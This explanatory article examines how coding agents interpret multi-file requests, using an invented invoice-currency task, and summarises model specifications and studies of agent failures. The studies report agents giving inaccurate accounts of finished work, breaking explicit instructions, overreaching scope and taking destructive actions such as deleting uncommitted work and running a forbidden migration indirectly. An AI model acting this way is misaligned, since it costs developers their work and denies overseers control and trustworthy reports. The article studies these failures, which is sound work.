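# How coding agents make decisions in multi-file tasks and keep to what the user wanted

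## How a coding agent works and what it means to keep the user's intent

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools for reading files, editing them and executing commands, until it declares the task finished. Programmers use coding agents to fix bugs, add features and reorganise existing software. The user types a request in ordinary language, often only two or three sentences, and gets back changes that may span many files. To produce them, the agent makes dozens of small choices, such as which files to read, how to interpret a vague word, whether to change a neighbouring function and when to stop. Users seldom review these choices individually, though the result depends on all of them. Tasks that involve several files are harder because the files have to be consistent, and a choice in one constrains what the agent can do in the others.

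Take an invented case, which will serve as the illustration throughout. A company's software issues every invoice in euros, though many of its customers live elsewhere. A developer there writes to a coding agent:

> Show invoices in each customer's own currency. Keep the existing API fields unchanged, and don't run the database migration until I have looked at it.

Other programs fetch the company's data through the API, and its fields are the named values they receive, such as `total`. A migration is a script that changes the structure of a database, here by adding a place to store a currency. It can be hard to undo once it has run on real records. Six files need changes: the data model (the code that defines what an invoice contains), the migration, the API serializer (which turns an invoice into API fields), the PDF template, the CSV export for spreadsheets, and the tests.

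### The loop

A run begins with the harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools, permissions, prompts and memory. The harness assembles a text containing general instructions, a description of each tool, the user's request and usually an instruction file (such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md), which gives an agent lasting instructions for a project. The model generates a continuation of this text, typically some reasoning followed by a tool call. In the invoice case, the first call might be a search for every line that mentions `total`. The harness checks the call against its permissions, executes it, adds the result to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

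Each turn of this loop is called a step and includes the agent's reasoning, its action and the result. The agent may spend ten steps reading, edit the data model at step eleven, run the tests at step twenty, and go back to the serializer when two fail. The full record of a run's steps is called its trajectory.

The loop ends when the model signals that it is ready to hand back control. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, explains the mechanism (OpenAI, 2025). Every message from the model carries a true-or-false marker for whether it is ready to hand back control, and the cycle of tool calls and results continues until the marker is true. The application assigns each message its role (user, tool and so on), but the model generates the marker. The run therefore ends on the model's judgement, whatever the state of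 the invoice code, unless somebody has built a further check into the harness.

At step forty, the model also has no record of step three except the text in its context window, which has a maximum length. When a session exceeds that length, some of the text has to be left out. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT shortens long conversations, favouring the newest and most relevant material, and that the user may not know which parts are still available to the model. A sentence about a migration that the user typed at the start of the afternoon could easily be lost.

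Faults in the model, the harness and the repository (the project's files and their history) call for different repairs, so it helps to distinguish what each contributes. Suppose the migration runs when the developer didn't want it to. The model may have issued the migration command directly, or it may have issued a harmless-looking command to start the application, in a repository whose start-up script applies any pending migration. A harness that required approval for database commands might have stopped the migration in either case, though a crude filter would catch only the direct command. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) likewise separates the model, which the Spec covers, from the wider product, which includes memory features, monitoring and policy enforcement.

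Most of what an agent learns during a run comes from the repository. Under the 2025 Spec, text that arrives through a tool has no authority of its own. A source file comment such as "always run migrations after editing this" is information for the agent to weigh, and the developer's instruction outranks it. OpenAI softened this rule in October 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. In some cases, models may now treat relevant tool output as having implicit authority, where that agrees with the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. That seems right for code. The agent ought to follow a repository note that the company stores all money in cents, even though the developer never mentioned it.

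### How benchmarks score a run

Much of the published evidence on coding agents comes from issue-fixing benchmarks, many of them modeled on SWE-bench, which was released in 2023. SWE-bench pairs real problem reports from open-source Python projects with the code changes the maintainers made to resolve them. The agent receives the report and the repository as it stood before the fix. When the agent stops, the scorer takes its patch (the set of code changes a run has produced at a given moment) and runs tests that the agent never saw. Some of these hidden tests failed before the maintainers' fix and must now pass, while the others already passed and must still pass.

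This is an easy, repeatable way to check whether the code now behaves as those tests require. (The tests have their own defects, which belong in the discussion of testing.) But the score is based only on the patch, not the trajectory. In the invoice case, a hidden test could confirm that a customer in Osaka gets an invoice in yen. That test would still pass if the agent had run the migration along the way, rewritten an unrelated module, or guessed the answer to the exchange-rate question without mentioning it. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore good evidence of technical skill but rather weak evidence that the agent kept to what the user wanted.

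### What the user wants

Intent here means what the user wants from the task, including what they don't state in the request. An agent can satisfy one layer of intent while missing another.

The literal instruction is that amounts should appear in the customer's currency. Its purpose is presumably to let customers read and pay their invoices without converting the amounts themselves. An agent that replaced the euro sign with a yen sign and left the figure at 100 would produce an invoice that shows yen, but it would also cut a 100-euro bill to less than one euro.

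The developer also has unstated standards that a competent colleague would take for granted. For example, yen amounts have no decimal places, new code follows the conventions of the existing code, and nobody signs the company up for a paid exchange-rate service without asking. The repository documents some of these standards, but only the developer knows the others.

The sentence about the migration belongs to a different layer. It is a standing constraint, a user's rule about how the work must proceed that stays in force. An agent can break it during a run and still produce a flawless patch. The constraint also has a release condition that only the developer can meet. Suppose that forty steps in she sees a sample PDF and writes "looks good, carry on". She probably hasn't looked at the migration, so an agent that takes the remark as permission is guessing. Similarly, under the 2025 Spec,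 the model should assume that the earlier context still applies when it is unclear whether a new message changes the subject.

Even a firm prohibition has to be interpreted, however. Each time the tests run, the web framework Django builds a temporary database and applies every migration to it. Taken literally, the developer's rule would forbid the agent to test its work. She almost certainly meant to protect real data, which a temporary database does not threaten. The agent should therefore run the tests and tell her that they apply migrations.

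The instruction "Keep the existing API fields unchanged" has a similar gap between wording and purpose. Suppose the field `total` holds 100 euros. The agent could keep the field's name and type but fill it with the equivalent in yen. The field would be unchanged in one sense, but every outside program that reads `total` as euros would misread the amount, and protecting those programs was surely the point. Leaving `total` alone and adding new fields beside it looks safer, though the request does not mention new fields either.

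The request is therefore underspecified: several substantially different results would fit its wording. Any choice that the request leaves open and the agent makes without instruction is an assumption. The invoice task involves the following assumptions, among others.

| File | Choices the request leaves open |
|---|---|
| Data model | Whether a customer's currency follows from the billing country, the contract or a stored preference; what to do when none exists; whether to store the converted amount or calculate it at each viewing |
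| Migration | Whether old invoices get a currency as well; whether the new column may stay empty; how to reverse the change |
| API serializer | Whether "unchanged" covers values as well as names; whether new fields are welcome |
| PDF template | Symbol or three-letter code ("$" fits several currencies); whether the euro amount stays visible; how to present tax |
| CSV export | Whether a spreadsheet counts as "showing" an invoice; whether a new currency column would upset programs that import the file |
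| Tests | Which existing expectations the request has made obsolete; which exchange rate to fix for testing |

Some choices affect all six files. The exchange rate could be the one from the day the invoice is issued or the day it is viewed. If it is the rate on the day of viewing, a customer who opens the same invoice twice might owe two different amounts. Rounding each line instead of only the total can change the result by a cent, a difference accountants notice.

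The scope limits the agent's open choices. It covers the changes and actions that the developer authorises in the request, explicitly or by clear implication. Editing the PDF template is within scope although the developer never named it. Deleting an old report generator because it looked unused would be overreach, which means an action outside the scope. The CSV export is a borderline case, and reasonable developers would disagree about whether it is in scope.

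### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies have published documents that say how a model should handle such gaps. OpenAI published a reorganised Model Spec on 29 October 2026, replacing the version dated 18 August 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models now take more consequential actions, and so need to understand human intentions well enough to judge situations their instructions do not address. The new Spec puts "faithfulness to human intent" first among five values.

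The Model Spec's central passage on filling in details, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's commentary *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), describes two opposite failures. A model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases its users did not foresee, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgement with its own. The model may point out what the user has overlooked, but it must not act as if the user has already made the decision it predicts. *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (Infobae, 2026) reports an example from the Spec about comparing job offers. The model may rely on a priority the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it states the assumption and lets the person correct it. An invoice agent could likewise infer the currency from the billing country if it told the developer somewhere she would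 see it.

The Spec also covers lasting instructions. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who has asked the model to stop him ordering sweets on impulse. If he later asks for a chocolate dessert, the model should ask one simple question and place the order if he confirms. If he orders cupcakes for his child's class, it should not ask anything. The rule's purpose determines when it applies, much as with the migration and the throwaway test database.

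Guidance on side effects dates from September 2025, when OpenAI added two principles for agents. One was that the model should minimise and disclose irreversible actions, prefer reversible ones and disrupt as little as possible. OpenAI later described this principle as a set of considerations to balance against finishing the task quickly and well, rather than a mechanical rule. In the invoices example, the agent can easily undo writing the migration file by deleting it, but running the migration is not easy to undo, so running it calls for much more caution even without the developer's explicit ban.

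The October 2026 revision moved side-effect control from "root" level, which no user can override, to "user" level, which a user can override explicitly. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he reports that Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's models, thinks it makes no functional difference. There is a decent case for the change in coding, because a developer with a disposable copy of a project should be able to tell the agent that it may delete anything. Since only explicit instructions override user-level defaults, the agent still may not infer such permission just because the developer seems to be in a hurry. A related rule is at root level: the model must treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation or a test.

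In the other principle of September 2025, on scope, OpenAI compared the model to a consultant under contract and said it may act only with the user's explicit or implicit agreement on permitted actions, subgoals and costs. In one of the new examples, Clubic reports, the model should propose limits of $4,000 and twenty-four hours before booking a business trip to London, and it may never exceed them, even where doing so would serve the user. In another, the user wants a $150 flight-change fee waived by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for the bereaved. The model may not invent a death in the family, and has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. The revised text also bars a model from getting round a restriction by delegation or indirect action, which would cover the agent that starts the application knowing that the start-up script will run the migration.

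Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published on 21 January 2026, plays a comparable part for Claude, the company's family of models. Anthropic uses it in training and treats it as the final authority on how Claude should behave. According to the document, Claude should interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and should consider the goals and unstated standards behind them, which are close to the layers set out above. Like a conscientious professional, Claude should also stay within what it has the authority to do. Because waiting for a human takes time, Claude should look for ways to ask a question and keep working meanwhile during long autonomous tasks, or make its choices clear and reversible. Pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action.

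Mowshowitz sees the documents as different in kind, with OpenAI writing principles and rules of action and Anthropic emphasising character and virtue. The practical difference is probably small for the invoice task. Under either document, the agent leaves the migration alone, picks a sensible source for the customer's currency and reports what it picked. Behaviour could differ where no rule fits, because OpenAI's model would look for an authorisation and Anthropic's would work out what a good professional would do.

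Neither document is evidence of how agents behave. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI concedes its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. OpenAI had earlier explained that training lags behind the text, cannot cover every situation, and sometimes generalises in unintended ways. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The invented bereavement supports his point, since hardly anyone would defend it. It is harder to decide whether "show invoices" includes the CSV export, and that kind of question is far more common in programming.

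### How small choices add up

The risks in the table above look small individually, but they add up over a run. Suppose a run involves 50 choices, each of which fits the user's intent with probability 0.99, independently of the rest. The probability that all of them fit is 0.99^50, or about 0.61, so roughly two runs in five would contain at least one misfit. If tests or a reviewer catch and correct half the misfits, each choice ends up wrong with probability 0.005, and the probability that all 50 fit rises to 0.995^50, or about 0.78.

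More generally, if a run has n choices, a misfit rate q and a share c of misfits corrected, the chance that it ends with no misfits is (1 − q(1 − c))^n. For small q this is close to e^(−nq(1 − c)), so doubling the number of choices lowers the chance about as much as doubling the misfit rate. For a 50-choice run without any correction to have a 0.95 chance of ending with no misfits, each choice would have to fit about 999 times in 1,000.

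The numbers are illustrative (the next section gives measured rates of departure), and the model is crude. Its worst assumption is that the choices are independent. If the invoice agent decides early on that "show" means swapping the currency symbol, the data model, the template, the export and the tests will all contain the mistake. At the extreme, where all 50 choices are either right or wrong together, 99 runs in 100 are perfect and the remaining one is wrong throughout. The average number of misfits per run is 0.5 with or without independence, but correlation concentrates them in fewer, worse runs. An early misreading therefore does more damage, though it may also be easier to notice.

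Many misfits are also harmless. The developer may have pictured "JPY" where the agent printed "¥", and not care. If only one misfit in five matters to her, the chance that a run has none that matter is 0.998^50, or about 0.90. But this calculation weights all misfits equally, and running a migration on live data can do far more harm than choosing the wrong symbol.

Some mistakes are also more likely to be corrected than others. The tests will catch a crash in the serializer, but they are much less likely to catch a conversion at the wrong day's rate, because the agent that assumed the rate probably wrote the test using the same assumption.

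## Where agents depart from what users wanted in real sessions

Some programmers publish their conversations with coding agents alongside their code, so researchers can see what happened when an agent got something wrong. For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gathered 20,574 of these sessions from 1,639 repositories and looked for places where the developer objected. A session is one conversation, which may contain several requests and therefore several runs. The sessions date from September 2024 to April 2026. Developers used an agent inside a code editor such as Cursor in 12,231 sessions and a command-line agent, usually Claude Code, in the other 8,343.

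### How the researchers found the departures

The study counts a departure only if the developer corrected it or complained about it in the conversation. A language model, GPT-5.4, read each session in full, because an objection may make sense only in light of an earlier instruction. It wrote a short description of each departure it found and quoted the supporting messages, producing 29,896 records.

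Many of the records were wrong. When the researchers read 100 by hand, they found that the model sometimes recorded a fault when the developer hadn't minded the agent's behaviour. It also recorded faults that couldn't be confirmed from the log, such as failing to edit a file, because many tools don't display their edits in the chat. The researchers therefore had GPT-5.4 judge every record again on whether the quotations alone supported the description, and 16,118 records (53.9%) passed.

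Two people then checked 200 of the remaining records and accepted 93% as genuine. They also checked 30 sessions for missed episodes and scored each from 0 to 2 for completeness, with an average of 1.77. That is a good result from a small sample, though it covers only departures that a developer mentioned.

GPT-5.4 also labeled each episode's form, cause, damage and repair. On a sample of 100, its labels for form matched the experts' agreed labels 84% of the time. It did worse on cause (72%) and severity of damage (64%), where the experts often disagreed with each other. The figures for form are therefore more reliable than those for cause and damage.

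### Seven forms of departure

The most common form is constraint violation, at 38.33% of episodes. The category covers any instruction the developer stated literally, so it is broader than the standing constraints described earlier. In one case, a developer asked for a minimal database change to allow empty values in a single column, and the agent expanded it into a full migration workflow. Other agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them not to.

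Tang and colleagues' longest example is more serious but doesn't fit the category well. A developer wanted users to be able to log in without passwords. The agent made a configuration change that recreated the store of user accounts and destroyed existing data, and its next changes would have deleted the store again. The record includes no earlier instruction to leave the store alone, and according to its description, the agent should have inferred that rule once the loss became visible.

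Misread intent accounts for 26.95%. In one case, a developer asked "could we paginate?" and the agent built a page that loads more items as the user scrolls. The developer then asked how to get to the next page. Either scrolling or separate pages would have satisfied the request as worded.

In 22.58% of episodes, the agent gave an inaccurate report of its own work. One developer asked for an item-by-item check that a task was complete and working. The agent replied that all ten parts were finished, but the developer then tried the feature and got an error about a missing database column. More than a quarter of these episodes also involved a constraint violation, often because the agent claimed to have met a condition it had not.

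In faulty implementation (17.82%), the most familiar kind of failure, the agent attempts the right task but writes incorrect code. One agent, asked for more thorough tests, wrote a test that expected a function to return the year 1961 when it returned 1936.

In a wrong diagnosis (11.56%), the agent misreads the project rather than the request. For example, a website failed to build because of warnings in named source files. The agent told the developer that those files didn't exist in the project and blamed an outdated configuration. The developer ran the build again and got errors from the same files.

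Overreach makes up 10.20% here, though controlled experiments, covered later, measure it more directly. In one case, a developer asked why the second slide of a presentation was showing in landscape format. The agent took the question as a complaint and changed the format to 4:3, but the developer wanted the whole presentation in 16:9 landscape.

The least common form, at 2.87%, is execution error, in which the agent issues a command that cannot work as written. For example, one agent joined two commands with `&&`, which the developer's version of PowerShell did not accept.

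These shares add up to more than 100% because an episode can have several labels. GPT-5.4 gave one label to 11,267 episodes, two to 4,764, three to 86 and four to a single episode, an average of about 1.31. The slide episode is labeled both overreach and misread intent, as are 39% of overreach episodes. Because of this overlap, the two labels together cover about 33% of episodes, although their shares add up to 37%.

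### What the assigned causes explain

The study attributes 44% of cases of misread intent to a gap in the developer's request, which the agent might have filled by asking a question. It attributes 41% of wrong diagnoses to premature action, meaning that the agent acted before it had looked at enough of the project.

The main cause given for constraint violations is much less informative, because it mostly restates the problem. About 74% are labelled "instruction-following failure", which the labelling instructions reserve for cases where an agent disobeyed a clear instruction and no more specific mechanism explains why. Similarly, the study attributes two-thirds of overreach cases to "scope overreach". For roughly half of the faulty implementations and inaccurate reports, GPT-5.4 could not determine a cause from the conversation.

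A few constraint violations (4.91%) can be traced to an agent following its usual habits instead of a stated preference. One agent added checks for unusual inputs to a script that the developer wanted kept minimal, although the data had already passed validation.

Loss of context accounts for only 4.30% of all episodes, but the true share could be higher. Logs can show that an agent broke an early instruction, but not whether the instruction was still in its context window. Some episodes that appear here as disobedience may therefore be cases where compaction removed the instruction, a problem covered in a later section.

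### What the departures cost and who repaired them

In 90.50% of the 16,118 episodes, the only harm was extra effort for the developer or lost trust, such as when she had to repeat an explanation or check a claim that turned out to be false. Another 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build. Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, mostly because the agent had exceeded an explicit limit on its authority. One agent finalised a release without confirmation, and another rewrote a project's version history and deleted uncommitted work. Nine of the 11 affected the wider project or outside systems, compared with about 22% of the easily reversed cases.

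The exact figure of 90.50% is uncertain. The labelling instructions reserve the effort-only category for mistakes that never reached the project, but the infinite-scroll episode is in that category even though the agent had apparently built the feature, whereas the slide change counts as damage. When Tang and colleagues repeated the analysis on 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8, the boundary between effort and reversible damage was one of the main points on which the two models' labels differed. Hard-to-reverse damage stayed below 2% with either model, so it is more certain that such damage is rare among the departures developers noticed.

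The log shows a repair in only 1,504 episodes, or 9.33%. In 91.49% of these, the agent fixed the problem only after a correction from the developer. The developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%. The last figure undercounts self-correction because the study identifies episodes by looking for complaints, and an agent that fixes its error before anyone complains will generally not produce one. Some of the remaining 90.67% of episodes may also have been repaired, since developers tend to report failures but move on silently when a fix works.

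### Editors, the command line and the trend

Constraint violations make up 49.49% of episodes on the command line and 32.26% in editors. Faulty implementation makes up a larger share in editors (22.89%) than on the command line (8.49%). Gaps in the developer's request are also a more common cause of episodes in editors.

But these are shares of unequal totals. Editor sessions had 13.2 episodes per 100 developer messages, while command-line sessions had 5.1. Multiplying these rates by the shares gives roughly 4.3 constraint violations per 100 messages in editors and 2.5 on the command line. Command-line agents may therefore break explicit instructions less often per message, even though such violations make up a larger share of their episodes.

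Of the damaging episodes on the command line, 31.03% affected the state of the project, for example through a commit to the wrong branch, compared with 12.70% in editors. The shares that affected outside systems were 7.82% on the command line and 1.60% in editors. Developers give command-line agents more deployment and version-control work, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the interface, because the two groups also used different agents for different tasks. Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison using only sessions from SpecStory, a tool for saving chat histories that supplied all the editor sessions and some of the command-line ones. Constraint violations were still more common among the command-line episodes, at 44.75%. Using a single source removes differences between data sources, but developers may still choose the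 command line for longer tasks with more constraints.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the fitted rate of episodes that developers complained about fell by about 12 per 100 messages. Some of that fall may come from the growing use of command-line agents, which had the lower rate in the combined data.

Constraint violations and inaccurate self-reporting also came to make up a larger share of problems, while faulty implementation, wrong diagnosis and overreach came to make up a smaller one. A type of problem can make up a larger share even as it becomes less frequent. For example, if episodes fell from 20 to 10 per 100 messages while the share of constraint violations rose from 30% to 45%, violations would fall from 6 to 4.5 per 100 messages.

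The share of constraint violations rose significantly in both editor and command-line sessions. The evidence for a rise in inaccurate self-reporting is weaker, because its share rose significantly only when the researchers pooled the two kinds of session. The shift towards the command line, where inaccurate self-reports are more common, could explain part of that rise. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards working code and completed tasks, which are easier to measure than obedience to a developer's rules or honest reporting. This explanation is plausible, but researchers cannot test it with logs of this kind.

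### How often developers push back

Some of the 20,574 sessions came from an early release of SWE-chat, a dataset that has since more than tripled. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the September 2026 version, which has almost 18,000 sessions and 229,000 prompts from developers. In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts and interrupted the agent on 4.5%. Together, these made up 50.2% of prompts. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

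The 46% is about nine times the command-line rate of 5.1 episodes per 100 messages, mainly because the studies count different things. Tang and colleagues can treat several complaints about one problem as a single episode, and they discarded nearly half of their candidate episodes. Baumann and colleagues classify every prompt separately, and their "correction" category includes prompts in which a developer changes the requirements midway. Their classification model correctly identified whether a prompt was pushback in 79 of 100 test cases, and its instructions favoured pushback in uncertain cases where the prompt contained words such as "wrong" or "undo".

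When users pushed back, they more often corrected how the agent pursued a goal than changed the goal itself. They redirected the overall goal in only 4.6% of sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the committed code, and in 8.0% of other sessions, so changed requirements probably don't explain most of the pushback. Most sessions still ended reasonably well, with 87.5% scoring at least 50 out of 100 for success. For many developers, pushback seems to be a normal part of getting usable work from an agent.

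Neither study measures the misfit rate per choice used in the earlier arithmetic. SWE-chat has nearly nine tool calls per prompt, so 5.1 episodes per 100 messages would mean about one visible departure per 170 tool calls. This comparison is very crude because a tool call may involve several choices or none worth mentioning, and the estimate leaves out every departure that the developer missed or tolerated.

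Interruptions often come just as the agent is about to start work. Claude Code's call to exit planning mode makes up 0.1% of all tool calls but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption. Users see the plan, dislike it and stop the agent before it edits anything. In one case, a user asked for a change to a README file, but the agent began installing software, so the user interrupted and repeated the request word for word.

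Another measure is how much of the agents' code users kept. In the September data, 59.4% of the lines agents wrote survived into the user's commits (saved versions of the project), up from 44.3% in the April release. Users deleted about 30% before committing, and the rest were lines that agents rewrote or users edited. The rise may reflect better agents, but the sample also changed. The number of repositories grew from 205 to 707, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%.

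Whether an agent's code survives only roughly indicates what the user wanted. A developer may delete a useful experiment or commit code she hasn't read. When agents wrote nearly all of the committed code, 65.0% of their lines survived. Baumann and colleagues note that this could mean the code was better targeted or that developers checked it less carefully.

Chat logs also miss corrections that developers make directly in the code. *SWE-Touch*, a benchmark in which users change the code while the agent is working, found that users edited the repository in 59% of SWE-chat sessions. Many of these edits will be ordinary programming, but some will fix the agent's mistakes without any mention in the chat. Small faults in code are especially likely to go unmentioned, because fixing a line can be quicker than describing the problem, whereas users tend to complain when an agent breaks an instruction.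 The 38.33% for constraint violations may therefore be too high relative to the 17.82% for faulty implementation.

Both studies also rely on sessions that developers chose to share, so they overrepresent early adopters and leave out private company code. In SWE-chat, about 16% of sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool. A user who abandons an agent's work entirely never commits the log, so some of the worst failures are probably missing too.

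### Why developers step in

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. When asked why they intervene, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 54% said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% said it had changed more than they requested. Only 34% cited a risky or destructive command. These answers closely match the chat logs, in which most departures waste effort and few cause lasting damage.

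Most developers wanted agents to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code (65%) and when instructions were ambiguous (57%). Past problems with agents seem to shape these preferences. Among developers who had intervened because an agent misunderstood the task, 66% wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous, compared with 40% of the others. Among those who had intervened because an agent changed too much, 59% wanted agents to check before departing from the original plan, compared with 34% of the others.

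When an agent stopped for approval, 64% of developers in the survey often approved at least one type of action without close review, such as running destructive commands or reading files that contain passwords. The share was nearly as high, at 61%, among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. It was 70% among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, and 43% among those who knew of none. Heavier use of agents did not explain this gap, but the survey cannot show whether developers learned of the problems before or after they began approving actions without close review.

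In the invoice illustration, the developer might read every line of the patch and still approve the command that starts the application and runs the migration. If she never notices, she won't complain, and a study based on complaints will miss the episode. Only 20% of respondents said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

How much freedom an agent gets also depends on who is using it. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in reported autonomy, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained only 2.1%. Of the developers who gave usable answers about what would make them grant more autonomy, 66% wanted more reliable work, and 59% wanted to be able to see what the agent was doing, limit it, or undo its mistakes.

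These are self-reports, and Wu and colleagues do not claim that their respondents represent developers in general. They rejected 380 of 583 submissions, most of them because the respondents answered implausibly fast. The main results were in the same direction for respondents recruited through social media and referrals as for those from a paid research platform.

### Which choice each form comes from

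Tang and colleagues classify episodes by what went wrong, so matching them to the agent's choices takes some interpretation. The table lists the choice where each form of departure usually begins, roughly in the order of a run, though an agent can violate a constraint at any step. The examples are invented.

| Form | Choice at which it arises | Invoice illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis | What to read, and when to start editing | The agent blames the PDF template for a wrong amount that comes from the data model |
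| Misread intent | How to fill a gap in the request, and whether to ask | It uses the exchange rate on the day of viewing when the developer meant the day of issue |
| Overreach | What to change and what to leave alone | It redesigns the whole PDF while adding a currency |
| Constraint violation | Whether an instruction forbids the next action | It runs the migration before the developer has looked at it |
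| Faulty implementation | How to write the change, and what to test | It prints yen amounts with two decimal places |
| Execution error | Which command to run, and where | It starts the tests from the wrong folder |
| Inaccurate self-reporting | When to stop, and what to tell the user | It says that every export works without having tried the CSV file |

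## Deciding what to read and when to start editing

At the start of a run, an agent knows little about a project beyond the request, the instruction file and what the model learned in training. It also can't read the whole project. *SWE-Explore* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested code search on repositories that averaged about 760 files and 180,000 lines, not counting tests. So the agent has to guess which parts matter, and its later choices depend on that guess.

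In the invoice illustration, suppose that part of the code looks like this:

```python
# billing/models.py
class Invoice:
    @property
    def amount_due(self):
        return self.total

# reports/export.py
COLUMNS = ["number", "customer", "amount_due"]
row = [getattr(record, name) for name in COLUMNS]
```

The second file is the CSV export. It writes the invoice total into a spreadsheet, but it contains neither the word "invoice" nor the word "total". Instead, it uses `getattr`, a function that fetches a value from a record by name, to read `amount_due`, which is another name for `total`. Searches for "invoice" or "total" will miss this file, though some other searches will find it.

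### How agents find code

A directory listing is quick to read and shows how the programmers organised the project. Here it includes a file called `reports/export.py`. The agent may guess that the company exports its invoices, but it would have to open the file to be sure.

Names are fairly good guides, however. *Evaluating Name-Only Directory Routing for One-Shot Code Search* (2026) compares single searches with no follow-up. On the 55 issues with the most reliable annotations, a method that used only the names in the directory tree recovered 44.3% of the relevant lines, compared with 24.6% for a full-text index and 11.6% for ripgrep, a popular text-search tool. A combined method recovered 49.9%, but it found every relevant line in only 15 of the full set of 82 issues.

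Text search finds every line that contains a given string, but the agent has to pick the right string. A search for `invoice.total` finds the serializer and the PDF template and misses the export. A search for `total` also finds the `amount_due` property, mixed in with shopping-cart totals and page counts. If the agent notices that line, a second search for `amount_due` finds the export.

The words in a bug report can also mislead a search. The Decoder's *AI coding agents find the right file but miss the exact lines* gives the example of a report about a "RuntimeWarning on Overflow", whose words appear far more often in the project's templates and documentation than in its source code.

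Zhang and colleagues tested how much the search method matters for repairs. For each method, they had the same coding agent attempt each fix while seeing only the five regions of the repository's code that the method ranked most relevant.

| Who or what chose the visible code | Issues fixed |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.7% |
| Keyword ranking (BM25) | 12.7% |
| Small semantic index | 23.3% |
| Keyword ranking (TF-IDF) | 26.0% |
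| Five general-purpose coding agents | 41.3–50.3% |
| Four specialised search agents | 44.7–59.3% |
| Reference regions | 59.7% |

A semantic index converts each piece of code into a list of numbers, so that pieces with similar meanings get similar numbers. The agent can then search for "code that shows invoice amounts" without guessing a variable name. That search would probably find the PDF template, but it might rank the export low because the export mentions only records and columns. The semantic index in the table used simple word-based numbers, and a stronger model might do better. *Agent Retrieval Bench*, whose tasks include finding the right tests and working out what a change will affect, found no search method that was best at everything.

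An agent can also follow the structure of the program, from a function to its callers or from a file to the files that import it. An editor's "find all references" command would lead from `total` to `amount_due`, but would probably stop there because `getattr` looks up the name only when the program runs. The agent could follow imports instead, since the code that passes invoices to the export has to load them from somewhere.

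*LLM Agents Can See Code Repositories* (2026) describes an agent that uses imports to find the file, function calls to find the logic, and then inheritance to check the result. GPT-5-mini used substantially fewer tokens and steps this way. CoSIL, the best specialised agent in the table, also follows links between pieces of code and scores 59.3%, almost the same as the reference regions. *One Tool Is Enough* (2025) argues that most agents neglect these links and rely on several search tools, which lets errors spread from one tool to the next.

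Running the program finds connections that are hard to see in the source code. The agent could export a test invoice for 100 euros and look for 100 in the spreadsheet. It could also make `total` raise an error in a throwaway copy of the code and see which tests fail. This would catch the `getattr` call, but only if a test runs the export. Running code can have side effects, such as triggering the migration.

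Finally, the harness can hand the search to a sub-agent, a separate model run that explores the code and returns a summary. This keeps the search's dead ends out of the main agent's context window. In one such design, from *RepoMirage* (2026), the exploring agent is instructed to run small checks and not to trust filenames. It writes a description of the relevant files for a second agent, which does the editing.

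The main agent may also miss whatever the sub-agent missed. If the main agent asks where invoices appear, the sub-agent might return only the PDF template. A request for all code that reads `total` under any name gives the sub-agent a reason to trace names such as `amount_due`. *Cost-Effective Repository Exploration for Agentic Issue Localization* (2026) compares models for this kind of search by the quality of the files they propose, their running time and their token use. Even with the right files, the main agent still has to find the relevant code inside them.

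### Finding the file but missing the lines

*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared patches by three agents (OpenHands, SWE-agent and Prometheus) with the maintainers' own patches, using tasks from two subsets of SWE-bench, Lite and Verified. A patch matched at a given level only if it changed everything the maintainers had changed at that level, but it could also make other changes. The ranges below cover the three agents.

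| What the patch matched | Successful runs | Failed runs, Lite | Failed runs, Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every file | 92.2–97.3% | 72.5–81.4% | 59.3–67.1% |
| Every function | 21.3–33.5% | 18.0–27.2% | 13.8–16.1% |
| Every block of lines, exactly | 2.7–8.4% | 0.5–1.6% | 0–1.3% |
| Every block, within five lines but not exactly | 9.3–12.6% | 3.9–10.4% | 2.4–5.2% |

Most failed patches changed the right files, although about a third or more on Verified did not. Mismatches below the file level are harder to interpret. About seven in ten patches that passed the hidden tests missed at least one function that the maintainers had changed, because a programmer can often fix the same fault by changing a caller or a helper function instead. The figures also cover only edits, so they don't show whether an agent read the right function before editing a different one.

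To study how agents search for relevant code, Zhang and colleagues collected at least two successful runs by strong models for each of 848 issues and took the lines read in every run. A language model added a few passages that seemed essential, and the researchers checked the result by hand. These reference regions averaged 1,578 lines in 4.3 files, while the patches changed an average of 1.4 files. Successful agents therefore read about three files for every file that had to change.

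When general-purpose agents such as Claude Code and Codex named the five code regions they considered most relevant, they usually found the right files but covered only 14 to 19% of the reference lines, The Decoder reports. The same pattern appeared when the researchers ran one agent with six different models.

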